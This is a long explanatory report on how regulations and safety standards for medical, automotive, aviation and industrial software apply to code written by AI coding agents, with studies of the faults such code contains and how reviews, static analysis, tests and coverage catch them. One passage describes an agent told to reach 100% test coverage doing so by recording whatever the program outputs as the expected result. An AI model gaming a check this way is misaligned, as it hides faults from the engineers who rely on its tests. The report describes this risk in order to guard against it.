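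Rozenau goes further and says that static analysis (checking code without running it), peer review and unit testing are mandatory for AI-generated code. That claim deserves some caution because Rozenau works for Parasoft, which sells static analysis and unit testing tools, and the press release also promotes its products. The point that AI-generated code is treated the same as handwritten code is better supported, since both accounts agree on it.

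MISRA C has no legal force of its own. It becomes binding when a customer writes it into a contract or a manufacturer adopts it in its own procedures. ISO 26262 cites it only as an example of a suitable coding guideline. Compliance also does not show that a program does the right thing. An analysis tool may catch a possible overflow in the dose formula but will not detect that the agent assumed the wrong drug concentration.

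### A coding model under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU laws cover and that an outside body must assess. The pump with a trained dosing model would probably qualify. A coding agent does not become part of the pump, and software development is not among the Act's other high-risk uses.

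A company that uses a coding agent at work is a "deployer" under the Act. The detailed duties for deployers apply to high-risk systems, so few of them affect this manufacturer. Article 4, which took effect in February 2025, called on deployers to make sure their staff understood AI well enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed softening that duty.

The code itself is probably conventional software under the Act, not an AI system. The definition in Article 3 depends on whether a system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and the dose formula only applies fixed rules, as it would if a person had typed them. The preamble leaves some doubt, because it excludes software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and a model wrote the formula's rules.

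The Act's dates therefore matter more for AI inside devices than for AI-generated code. As adopted, its requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices were to apply from 2 August 2027, and the Commission's November 2025 proposal would delay that to August 2028 at the latest. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but they fall on the company that supplies the coding model.

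### Liability for defective code

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive may affect the manufacturer more. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

The Directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured patient must prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability on the grounds that an AI agent wrote the faulty line.

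The manufacturer also cannot rely on its own failure to understand the code. The Directive generally allows a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not permit anyone to discover the defect. The defence fails if an ordinary test with a zero drug concentration would have exposed the fault, even if the manufacturer's engineers did not know about it.

The rules on evidence give development records new importance. If a patient receives an overdose and presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. This could include requirements, test results, review notes and any saved transcript of the agent's work. If the manufacturer fails to disclose this evidence, the court must presume that the pump was defective, although the manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

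A court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. The manufacturer may try to rebut these presumptions too, and good records help it do so. Records can also hurt its case, for example if a transcript shows that the agent reported a failed alarm test and an engineer released the code anyway. It is less clear what happens if the manufacturer never saved the transcript, because it would have nothing to disclose. It would still have to defend the pump without that evidence.

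The liability of the company behind the coding model is also uncertain. Makers of defective components can be liable alongside the manufacturer, but the Directive's preamble says that "the mere source code of software" is not a product. A model provider could argue that it supplied only text, which the manufacturer chose to compile and build into a pump.

### What public authorisations reveal

The number of authorised devices that contain AI-generated code is hard to estimate from public records. Most moderate-risk devices in the United States reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The public summary describes the device, its intended use, its technical differences from the earlier device and its test results. The rules do not require manufacturers to state in the summary who or what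 wrote the source code.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices identifies products that contain AI, not products whose code was written by AI. Only the first pump could appear on it. In the EU, manufacturers of implantable and highest-risk devices must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. Its required contents cover the device's purpose, risks and clinical evidence, but not the authorship of its code.

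Reviewers may know more than the public about how manufacturers use coding agents. A manufacturer might describe this use in its confidential development plan, and an auditor might ask about it on site. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their development methods private. The precedents described earlier, which Innolitics cites in favour of clearing AI-written software, do not show how the FDA has treated a device whose code it knew an agent had written.

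## Must the coding agent itself be validated?

Most safety rules allow a company to use an unproven tool if later steps would reliably catch the tool's mistakes, such as checking every line of the program against its requirements. A company that skips these checks relies on the tool and needs evidence that the tool works. Medical device makers call gathering this evidence "validation", while aircraft and car engineers call it "tool qualification".

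Whether a coding agent needs validation therefore depends on what it does and what checks follow. The agent in the infusion pump example could write the alarm code, write the tests for it, or decide whether it is ready for release. The fewer checks that follow the agent's work, the more the manufacturer has to know about the agent.

### ISO 13485 and the FDA's guidance

Clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to document how they validate "the application of computer software used in the quality management system". This system is the set of procedures a company uses to design, make and monitor its devices. Manufacturers must validate the software before they first use it and, where appropriate, after changes. The effort must be proportionate to the risk.

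The Johner Institute concludes that the clause applies to a language model that writes source code or extracts requirements from documents, because design and development are part of the quality system. The manufacturer must validate the whole application, which can include standing instructions, reference documents and settings as well as the model. This duty is the same whether the provider or the manufacturer runs the application.

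The FDA explains how to scale this work in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, issued on 3 February 2026, the day after the US regulation adopted ISO 13485. The guidance lists AI and machine-learning tools among the software its method can cover. Unlike the guidance, the underlying duty to validate is binding.

Under the FDA's method, a manufacturer first identifies what each software function does for production or the quality system, then considers what would happen if that function failed. The FDA classes a function as high process risk if its failure may cause a quality problem that "foreseeably compromises safety". The manufacturer must consider reasonably foreseeable failures even if they are unlikely, such as a power cut.

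The FDA gives the example of software that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, that person should reject a wrong delivery, so the risk is not high. If the software also does the checking, a wrong material could end up in a device, so the risk is high even if the ordering function is identical.

For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests more rigorous methods, such as scripted tests with written steps and expected results. For lower-risk functions, informal testing or an assessment of the supplier may be enough. The manufacturer can also do less if it later verifies all outputs of the process. In each case, the manufacturer records the intended use, the risk analysis, what it did, any problems it found and its conclusion. The FDA accepts that a manufacturer may be unable to audit a software supplier and lets it use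 other evidence, such as certifications.

The guidance makes no recommendations on verifying or validating the software in a device, so it does not help the manufacturer decide how to test the pump's dose code, which comes under the older *General Principles of Software Validation*. It is more relevant to the agent as a tool, but the FDA's list of supporting software does not mention tools that write device software, though it includes tools that test production or quality-system software.

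In the closest example, a developer used a debugger while writing quality-system software and removed all debugger content before the software went into use. The FDA did not consider the debugger part of the quality system and recommended only a "least-burdensome approach" to ensuring that it worked. A coding agent is different because its output stays in the product.

An agent that approves code without human review looks more like the FDA's examples of high process risk. These include software that decides whether a product is acceptable "with limited or no additional human awareness or review".

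### Product code, test code and test plans

The Johner Institute would accept full checks of a tool's output in place of validating the tool, but it acknowledges that clause 4.1.6 contains no such exception. It relies on a similar rule for production processes, which manufacturers need not validate if later monitoring or measurement verifies the output. It also argues that because the duty to validate is proportionate to risk, it disappears when there is no additional risk. An auditor might not accept this interpretation.

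The institute applies its argument to different kinds of work:

| What the model writes | Must the manufacturer validate it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Product code | No, if the usual checks follow | Compilers, reviews, code analysis and several levels of testing can expose errors |
| Software architecture | Borderline; it needs a good reason not to | Reviewers and programmers examine the design but may miss an error |
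| Test code | Borderline; it depends on later checks and the software's criticality | Developers rarely test the tests |
| Test plan | Yes | A missing test is harder to notice than a wrong design |

Suppose the pump must sound an alarm when the flow exceeds its set rate by 10%, but the agent writes 20%. If the error is in the product code, a test based on the requirement will fail. If the error is in the test code, the test may pass a faulty alarm. If the agent leaves the excessive-flow case out of the test plan, every test may pass even though the alarm never sounds.

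A reviewer can catch the last error only by noticing that something is missing. The institute notes that reviews of test plans often happen near the end of a project, when time is short and motivation is falling. It advises validating tools more thoroughly if they are used late in development, because fewer later steps could expose their errors.

The institute's exception for critical algorithms would probably cover the pump's dose calculation. The exception seems to conflict with the institute's main argument, because full checks should make up for an unproven tool whatever the code does. It makes sense if no set of checks is complete, since a fault in the dose code that the checks miss could kill someone.

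The argument also assumes that people really do the checks. The institute warns that developers who are used to good code from their tool tend to check it less carefully, a problem known as automation bias. A better agent can make this worse, because a reviewer who has approved 500 correct routines in a row may only skim the next one. The institute recommends training and requiring "concrete review results". For example, a reviewer could record which alarm limits they compared with the requirements instead of ticking a box.

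If a manufacturer does have to validate an agent, the institute recommends testing it on examples for which experts have agreed on the right answer. Experts often disagree, so several people should label the examples. The metric must also suit the task. For an agent that writes test plans, the share of necessary safety tests its plans include is more useful than the plans' average quality. The institute does not expect perfection, since people make mistakes too, but it rejects errors that the existing method would not produce, such as invented legal requirements.

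If an agent completes about 300 representative tasks without an error, the formula used earlier for operating hours gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of such tasks. An agent with a 1% failure rate would still get about 20 of 2,000 routines wrong, so the manufacturer would have to check the code even after validating the agent.

### One agent, two ratings under ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, the decision about a tool depends on two ratings, which Siemens and other tool suppliers explain in their guides. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) rates confidence that the company will prevent or detect a tool malfunction. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases.

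Together, these ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. For a TI2 tool, TD1 leads to TCL1, TD2 to TCL2 and TD3 to TCL3. The company must qualify the tool only if its level is TCL2 or TCL3.

A TCL1 rating depends on the process around the tool as well as on the tool itself, so a tool can receive it without having been shown to be reliable. Validas, a tool qualification company, advises users of a TCL1 tool not to rely on its correctness and to verify everything it produces.

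Suppose an agent writes the function that switches on a car's brake lights. The agent could introduce an error, so it is TI2. One engineer reviews the function line by line against the approved requirements, and another writes the tests without seeing the code. If the company can justify high confidence in these checks, it can choose TD1. The agent is then TCL1 and needs no qualification.

The agent might also write the tests, correct the function until they pass and add it to the product without human review. If it works from the wrong assumption that the lights should come on only while the car is moving, both the function and its tests will contain the mistake. The company has little reason to expect anyone to detect it, so the rating becomes TD3 and the agent is classified as TCL3. The company must now qualify the model, even though the model and its task are the same as before.

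The two checks are worth most when they miss different faults. The probability that a fault gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(review misses) × P(tests miss, given that the review missed)

Suppose the review misses 20% of faults and the tests miss 10%. If the misses are independent, 2% of faults escape both. If the review also misses every fault that the tests miss, 10% escape both, five times as many.

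Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, warn of this problem when the code's generator and its checker come from the same model family. Most agents decide when to check their own work, but Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that a check the agent can skip is unreliable, and that the model that wrote the code is badly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny. In the coding assistant they built for AUMOVIO, a car parts supplier, developers can run the checking tool themselves on any code.

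Their results also show why a good score from an automatic checker does not justify TD1. They compared generated functions with AUMOVIO's production code, using simple pattern checkers based on the company's coding rules. In C, the best model averaged 1.22 violations per function, against 2.45 for the engineers. But the models often repeated safety checks inside every function, while engineers left out checks they knew another part of the program had made. The checkers counted these omissions as violations. The checkers also could not determine whether a function met its requirements, and the study did not test that.

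If the agent needs qualification, ISO 26262 offers four methods. The company can use evidence from earlier use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool, or use a tool whose developers followed a safety standard. For the strictest requirements, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends the last two. A general-purpose model was probably not developed to a safety standard, which leaves validation. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools* says the company must first identify the tool, its configuration, its use case, the environment it runs in and the highest ASIL involved. Validating the agent for writing brake light functions would not automatically cover writing their test plan.

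### Aircraft and industrial tools

Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, says that a company in aviation must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to meet a DO-178C objective and does not verify the output. A coding agent therefore does not need to be qualified to write flight software if its code goes through all the required reviews and tests.

If the company wants to omit some of that verification, DO-178C assigns a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the strictest, to 5. The level depends on the software's own level and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

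| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The output is part of the aircraft's software, and the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and its result justifies reducing other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error within its own task | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

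An agent that writes flight code meets Criterion 1. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives a tool that turns test cases into test procedures as an example of Criterion 3, and an agent could do the same job. Criterion 2 would apply if the company dropped another check because an agent had reviewed the code. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, so a tool that replaces one of them needs stronger evidence.

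DO-330, the companion document on tools, divides the work between the tool's user and its developer. The user writes down what the tool must do in the project, installs it in the working environment and tests it there. At the stricter levels, the developer must plan, specify, design and test the tool much as if it were aircraft software. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the tool's requirements must describe all its functions and should define how it responds to failures to avoid producing wrong output.

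A language model's provider could hardly meet these requirements. The model's ability to write an altitude filter came from training, not from a specification that engineers implemented, and those engineers cannot list every way the model might misunderstand a request. Pothon describes a fallback for Criterion 2 tools whose developers lack the evidence for TQL-4. The company may qualify such a tool at TQL-5 if it claims credit only for what the tool checks directly. This could help the company qualify an agent that reviews code, but not one that writes it.

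*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) also notes that the burden of qualifying a tool can cancel out the benefits of automation. The organisation it describes uses qualified tools for code analysis, test coverage and traceability. A company could use such tools to check code from an unqualified agent, although these checks would not show that the agent had interpreted the requirements correctly.

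IEC 61508 and the European railway standard EN 50716 sort tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the running program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it may miss a fault but cannot put one into the program. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the running program. An agent that writes product code is T3, while one that writes only tests is T2.

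Checking a tool's output can change its confidence level under ISO 26262, but not its class under IEC 61508. For a T3 tool, the company needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or manual. Without that evidence, the company can use effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause. These may include tests and analyses of the resulting code that are thorough enough for the safety integrity level. An unproven tool therefore needs strong checks on its output, as it does under ISO 26262.

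### What a qualified code generator offers

For many years, companies have qualified conventional code generators for safety-critical work. If an engineer's diagram contains a block that limits a pump's rate to between 0 and 50 millilitres per hour, such a generator writes the same two comparisons every time.

Three properties make such a tool suitable for qualification. It has a fixed version, so the evidence applies to the program that engineers use. It accepts a defined input language, so its developers can specify and test how it translates each kind of block and each permitted combination of blocks. It produces the same code each time it is given the same diagram, so earlier test results remain valid. With enough evidence of this kind, a company may be able to omit some checks of the generated code.

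A coding agent usually lacks a fixed version, repeatable output and a precise input language. Its provider may update the model, and the same request may produce different code. The imprecision of natural language is the hardest of these problems to fix. For example, "Keep the rate below 50" doesn't specify whether the pump should reject a higher setting or reduce it without warning. Each block in a diagram language can be tested, but no one can list every sentence an engineer might type. Successful tests of 300 requests therefore give much weaker evidence about the next request than block tests give about the next diagram.

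The agent can instead draw the diagram, and a qualified generator can translate it into code. Engineers can review and simulate the diagram before any code exists. The agent may still choose the wrong limit, but the existing evidence for the generator still covers the step from diagram to code.

The Johner Institute also bases how repeatable a model must be on what it replaces. A model that takes over work from people need only be as consistent as they are, but unpredictable results are unacceptable if conventional software already does the work correctly and repeatably. By this reasoning, an agent that replaces a code generator would have to meet a stricter standard than one that replaces a programmer.

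### When the provider updates the model

Switching the agent to a new model doesn't change code that has already been accepted, but it may invalidate the evidence about the agent. Clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485 calls for revalidation where appropriate after changes, and an ISO 26262 qualification applies only to a particular tool and configuration. According to the FAA, companies that modify older aircraft software must also reconsider tool qualification when they need new or changed tools.

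A company that relies on checking the output has less to redo, but it should still ask whether its checks would catch the new model's mistakes. If the old model's code often failed to handle a drug concentration of zero, engineers may have added tests for that. The new model's code may handle zero correctly but restart the pump automatically after an alarm, which nobody requested and no test covers.

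The Johner Institute recommends putting the model, prompts, reference documents and settings under version control, or at least documenting each version, and approving changes. A manufacturer can then run its validation tasks on a new model before developers start using it. This works only if the provider announces updates or offers fixed versions, and it may eventually withdraw old ones.

A manufacturer has more control if it can store a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and run the model itself. Zinovyeva and colleagues, for example, adapted the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and hosted their own versions. A manufacturer can keep such a model unchanged for years, but would miss later improvements.

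Settings can also make the output more repeatable. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At a temperature of zero, it normally picks the most likely piece. When two pieces are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences between servers can still change which one it picks, and every later piece depends on that choice. An agent also reads project files and test results, so an unchanged model may write different code after someone edits an unrelated file.

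Repeatability makes errors easier to reproduce and tests easier to interpret, but does not make the code correct. A fixed model that misreads "below 50" will misread it every time. Slightly different wording may also produce a different result that the manufacturer has not tested. Recording the model's version helps trace such errors later, but is no evidence that the model is suitable for the task.

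### How ISO and IEC class AI used in development

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety and AI, offers an example of a classification for AI tools. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it without changes. The scheme assigns AI to a usage level:

| Usage level | Where the AI is used |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it allows automated decisions |
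| A2 | In the safety-related system, but without automated decisions, for example for diagnosis |
| B1 | Only during development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Only during development, where the resulting function cannot make automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it |

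The agent that wrote the pump's dose formula would probably be at level B1, because the finished formula sets the dose automatically. The distinction between B1 and B2 depends on what the finished function does, not on how independently the agent worked, so an agent that wrote the formula overnight without supervision would be at the same level as one that suggested a single line.

The scheme then grades the AI technology itself. Class I means engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. Class II means they need additional methods, and Class III means no known methods are sufficient. A large language model is hard to place in Class I, because engineers cannot review its weights as they review a program. If it belongs in Class III, ISO and IEC knew of no suitable set of requirements for it at level B1 when they published the report.

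This does not ban coding agents. The report classifies AI by how far engineers can show that it has the necessary safety properties. Its classes do not settle the case where engineers verify all of an agent's code under existing standards, which the tool rules in ISO 26262 and DO-178C address more directly.

Keeping the AI separate from the safety function avoids this difficulty for some uses of AI, but not for an agent that writes safety code. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns level D to an AI system that helps operators understand a hydrogen leak. A separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown, so the AI's predictions do not control it. If an agent had written the shutdown system's code, its mistakes could disable the shutdown, and level D would not apply.

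According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series, through a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. Part 1 will contain requirements and is meant for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The scope in *Artificial intelligence*, the project record from the German standards body DIN, includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". The 2024 report's scope mentioned design and development but not verification, so the new wording more clearly includes agents that write or run tests.

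The series was still unpublished in October 2026, when the hydrogen paper described it as a committee draft. The comment period for Part 3, which gives application examples, had closed on 11 April, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A company that uses a coding agent must therefore still justify it under its own industry's tool rules.

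## How much checking does AI-generated code need?

A manufacturer that has not validated its coding agent relies on checking the code the agent writes. At a minimum, AI-generated code needs the checks that the safety rules require for any code whose failure could cause the same harm. Whether a manufacturer should do more depends on what mistakes agents make and which of those mistakes each check can miss.

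### Faults in code from older models

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) gave five free chatbots the same request for C++ code that implements popular checksum algorithms and complies fully with MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart of MISRA C. A checksum is a short number that lets a receiver detect whether data changed on the way. Each chatbot returned one program, which Umer then checked with PC-lint Plus, a static analysis tool.

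| Chatbot | Lines | Violations | Different rules broken | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | 8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | 4 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | 9 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 14 | Yes, with warnings |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | 9 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied fully, but the violation totals are a poor guide to how bad each one was. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. In ChatGPT's program, 12 of the 18 violations came from a single line of example data. Only one violation of a required rule was in the checksum functions, and ChatGPT corrected it when Umer pointed it out. Umer did not test whether the programs calculated checksums correctly, and one program per chatbot is too few to rank the chatbots.

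*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) used a larger sample. The researchers gave 81 requests for Python code to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Amazon CodeWhisperer, and searched the 567 resulting pieces of code for 12 common security weaknesses. They found 995 vulnerabilities and rated 98% of them high or critical. The share of pieces with at least one vulnerability ranged from 73% for CodeWhisperer to 90% for the four worst tools.

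These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, because the requests were designed to elicit such weaknesses and included no information about the larger application. More than a quarter of the vulnerabilities came from leaving web applications in debug mode, a developer setting that can let an attacker run commands. That fault could matter in the server that sends drug limits to the infusion pumps, but it has no equivalent in the pump's dose formula.

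Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Neither asked people to write the same programs, so they don't show that the chatbots did worse than programmers would have. In the comparison described earlier at the car parts supplier AUMOVIO, the engineers' C code broke more of the company's coding rules per function than the best model's did.

### Newer agents on embedded tasks

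Embedded software runs on a chip inside a device and controls physical equipment, so testing it is more like testing the pump's software. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) gave agents plain-text descriptions of five controllers. One, for a pressure vessel with a safety door, had to keep the vent open until it had valid readings from both the pressure sensor and the door, and never run the compressor while the vent was open.

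The agents could write tests and run their code on a simulated chip before submitting it. Hidden tests then ran the code against a simulation of the tank, heater or vessel. Each model had 15 attempts, three at each task. GPT-5.4 passed 14, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed 8, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model running on a single graphics card, passed 9. GPT-5.4's one failure was on the hardest task, which involved filtering a liquid, letting it settle, draining it, and starting again if it became cloudy. With so few attempts, GPT-5.4's true success rate could plausibly be from 70% to 99%. Newer models have since superseded it.

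*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 598 tasks. Its simulator runs the same compiled program that engineers would load onto a real chip and connects it to simulated sensors, buttons, motors and displays. When the agents had only a compiler, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed in the simulator.

Letting the agents run their programs and read the printed output raised the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues explain why with the example of a light sensor that had to switch between ultraviolet and visible light. One agent set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the program always reported zero. The output looked correct because the ultraviolet reading in an ordinary room is also zero. When the agent could set the simulated ultraviolet light to a high level,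 it saw that the reading stayed at zero and corrected the bit.

With this kind of control over the inputs, the overall success rate rose from about 80% to 89.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate, which varied by chip and programming framework, rose from 90–98% to 95–100%. The simulator and physical boards gave the same result for 98.3% of the programs that the team ran on both.

An agent that rarely fails on small tasks can still introduce faults into a complete device. Suppose the pump's software consists of 40 functions and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98 to the power 40, or about 45%, so the first complete version will more likely than not contain at least one faulty function that the manufacturer's checks have to find.

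### Human review

Suppose the pump's software has 20,000 lines and an engineer reviews 150 lines an hour, or one every 24 seconds. One complete reading takes about 133 hours. If the engineer can concentrate on this for four hours a day, it takes almost seven working weeks, and a second reviewer would double the total hours. If the agent then rewrites 5,000 lines a month, each reviewer needs another 33 hours a month to keep up.

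The manufacturer can reduce the burden of checking by keeping the most dangerous code small and separate. This is better than reading faster, which leaves less attention for each line. If the dose calculation and alarms take up 2,000 lines and the manufacturer can show that the rest of the program cannot interfere with them, one careful reading of those lines takes about 13 hours. The manufacturer can also ask the agent for shorter code, or reject a change that is too large to review properly.

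Reviewers are good at noticing a function that nobody requested or a number that differs from the requirement, but they are worse at predicting how code will behave over time when it controls a physical process. One of García-Carrasco and colleagues' tasks was a heated chamber in which the heater had to switch on below 47 °C and off above 52 °C. The chamber responded slowly, so its temperature could keep rising after the heater switched off, and it must never reach 56 °C. A reviewer could confirm that both switching temperatures matched the requirement and still approve a program that overheats the chamber. The task description therefore told the agent to switch the heater off early if the temperature was rising between 50 °C and 52 °C.

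A reviewer also needs something to compare the code with, because an engineer who reads only the agent's code and comments may find a clear, consistent explanation of the wrong behaviour. Automation bias, described earlier, makes this problem worse as agents improve.

### Static analysis

A static analysis tool can examine all 20,000 lines far faster than a reviewer and apply the same rules to every line. It can find errors that people easily overlook, such as a conversion that turns a negative number into a large positive one. A related problem, automatic conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, was the most common violation in Umer's programs, with 44 instances.

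An analysis tool finds only the patterns its rules describe. Morkonda and colleagues first used CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool, but its existing queries found no instances of six of the 12 weaknesses they were looking for, and three of those six had no query. When they used GPT-4o to look for the same six, it reported 436 instances in the same code. Some of these may be false alarms, and both methods may have missed others, but an engineer relying on CodeQL alone would have seen no reported instances of any of the six.

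A manufacturer should therefore record which rules and weaknesses its tool covers, and use other checks to show that the code meets its requirements.

### Tests based on requirements

In a requirements-based test, an engineer works out from the requirement what the software should do, then compares this with what it does. García-Carrasco and colleagues' simplest task shows how such a test can miss a fault. A controller had to switch a pump on when a tank's level fell below 30, switch it off when the level rose above 80, and leave it as it was between the two levels.

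An agent might test the controller at levels of 20 and 90 and get the right answer both times. The same controller might still wrongly switch the pump off at 50 while the tank was filling, or fail to switch it off when the sensor had sent no valid reading for one second. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn that such incomplete tests can convince an agent that its work is finished.

Where a test's expected result comes from matters as much as the number of tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models wrote more tests that accepted a fault as correct behaviour when they had seen the faulty program than when they had seen the corrected version. On average, only about 3% of the tests written from faulty code exposed the fault by failing on the faulty version and passing on the corrected one.

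*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in Java. The faulty program compared two pieces of text that had the same contents but different data types, which Java's standard comparison treats as unequal. A model given this program wrote a test expecting "false", while a model given the correct program wrote one expecting "true", the result the developers had intended.

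The pump's manufacturer can reduce this risk by having someone write the tests, or at least the expected results, from the approved requirements before the agent writes the code. If another agent writes them, it should not have access to the first agent's code.

### What structural coverage measures

Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise, which they call structural coverage. Statement coverage, the weakest common measure, counts how many instructions ran at least once. Decision coverage requires each decision, such as whether to sound an alarm, to come out both true and false. DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for aircraft software at Level A, which means tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

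Suppose the pump's alarm should sound when

(*A* and not *B*) or *C*

where *A* means that the flow is too fast, *B* that a nurse has muted the alarm, and *C* that there is air in the drug line. Muting silences the warning about fast flow but not the one about air. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | *A*: flow too fast | *B*: muted | *C*: air in line | Alarm should sound |
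|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in *A* and give different outcomes, so they show that *A* matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for *B*, and tests 3 and 4 for *C*. The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests are often enough.

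Decision coverage would need only tests 1 and 2. A program that sounded the alarm whenever the flow was too fast, ignoring the mute button and the air sensor, would pass both tests with full decision coverage. Test 3 would expose the error, because the alarm would sound even though the nurse had muted it.

MC/DC can miss faults too. Suppose the agent puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes

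*A* and (not *B* or *C*)

This program passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC for it too. But it will not warn about air in the line unless the flow is also too fast. If the engineers had replaced test 4 with one in which air is the only problem, they would have found the fault with the same number of tests.

Coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement because it compares the tests only with the code that exists. If the pump must also sound an alarm when its drug container is almost empty, and the agent left this out, the coverage tool can still report 100%. Someone will notice the omission only by comparing the requirements with the tests or the program.

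This is a particular risk when a manufacturer tells an agent to write tests until coverage reaches 100%. The agent can do this by running every line and recording whatever the program does as the expected result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* cautions that when tests are generated from faulty code, their coverage of that code does not necessarily show whether they would detect the fault. DO-178C guards against this by requiring engineers to derive tests from the requirements first and then use coverage to look for gaps.

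### When the author and the checker share a mistake

Suppose a requirement says that a muted alarm must sound again after two minutes. The engineers meant two minutes from when the nurse muted it, but the agent counts from when the alarm first sounded. If the same model also writes the test, it may make the same assumption, and the test will pass. Coverage will be complete, and static analysis will find nothing. A different test author might read the requirement correctly, but only if that author tends to make different mistakes from the model.

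Engineers have studied this question since the 1980s because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The device runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, two of three would rarely be wrong at once.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case far more often than independent failures would explain.

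Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. Using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. When they ran these programs on a million random cases, at least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' models often failed on the same cases.

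Most of the shared failures came from two of the program's 15 conditions, both of which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If two points are 10 kilometres apart and the third lies 100 metres to one side of their midpoint, a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 125 kilometres. A tester who made the same mistake would calculate the wrong expected answer and approve the program.

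Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two others can easily outvote it. Voting helped much less with mistakes that the programs shared. The worst 5% of single programs each failed at least 429 times, and the worst 5% of groups each failed at least 419 times.

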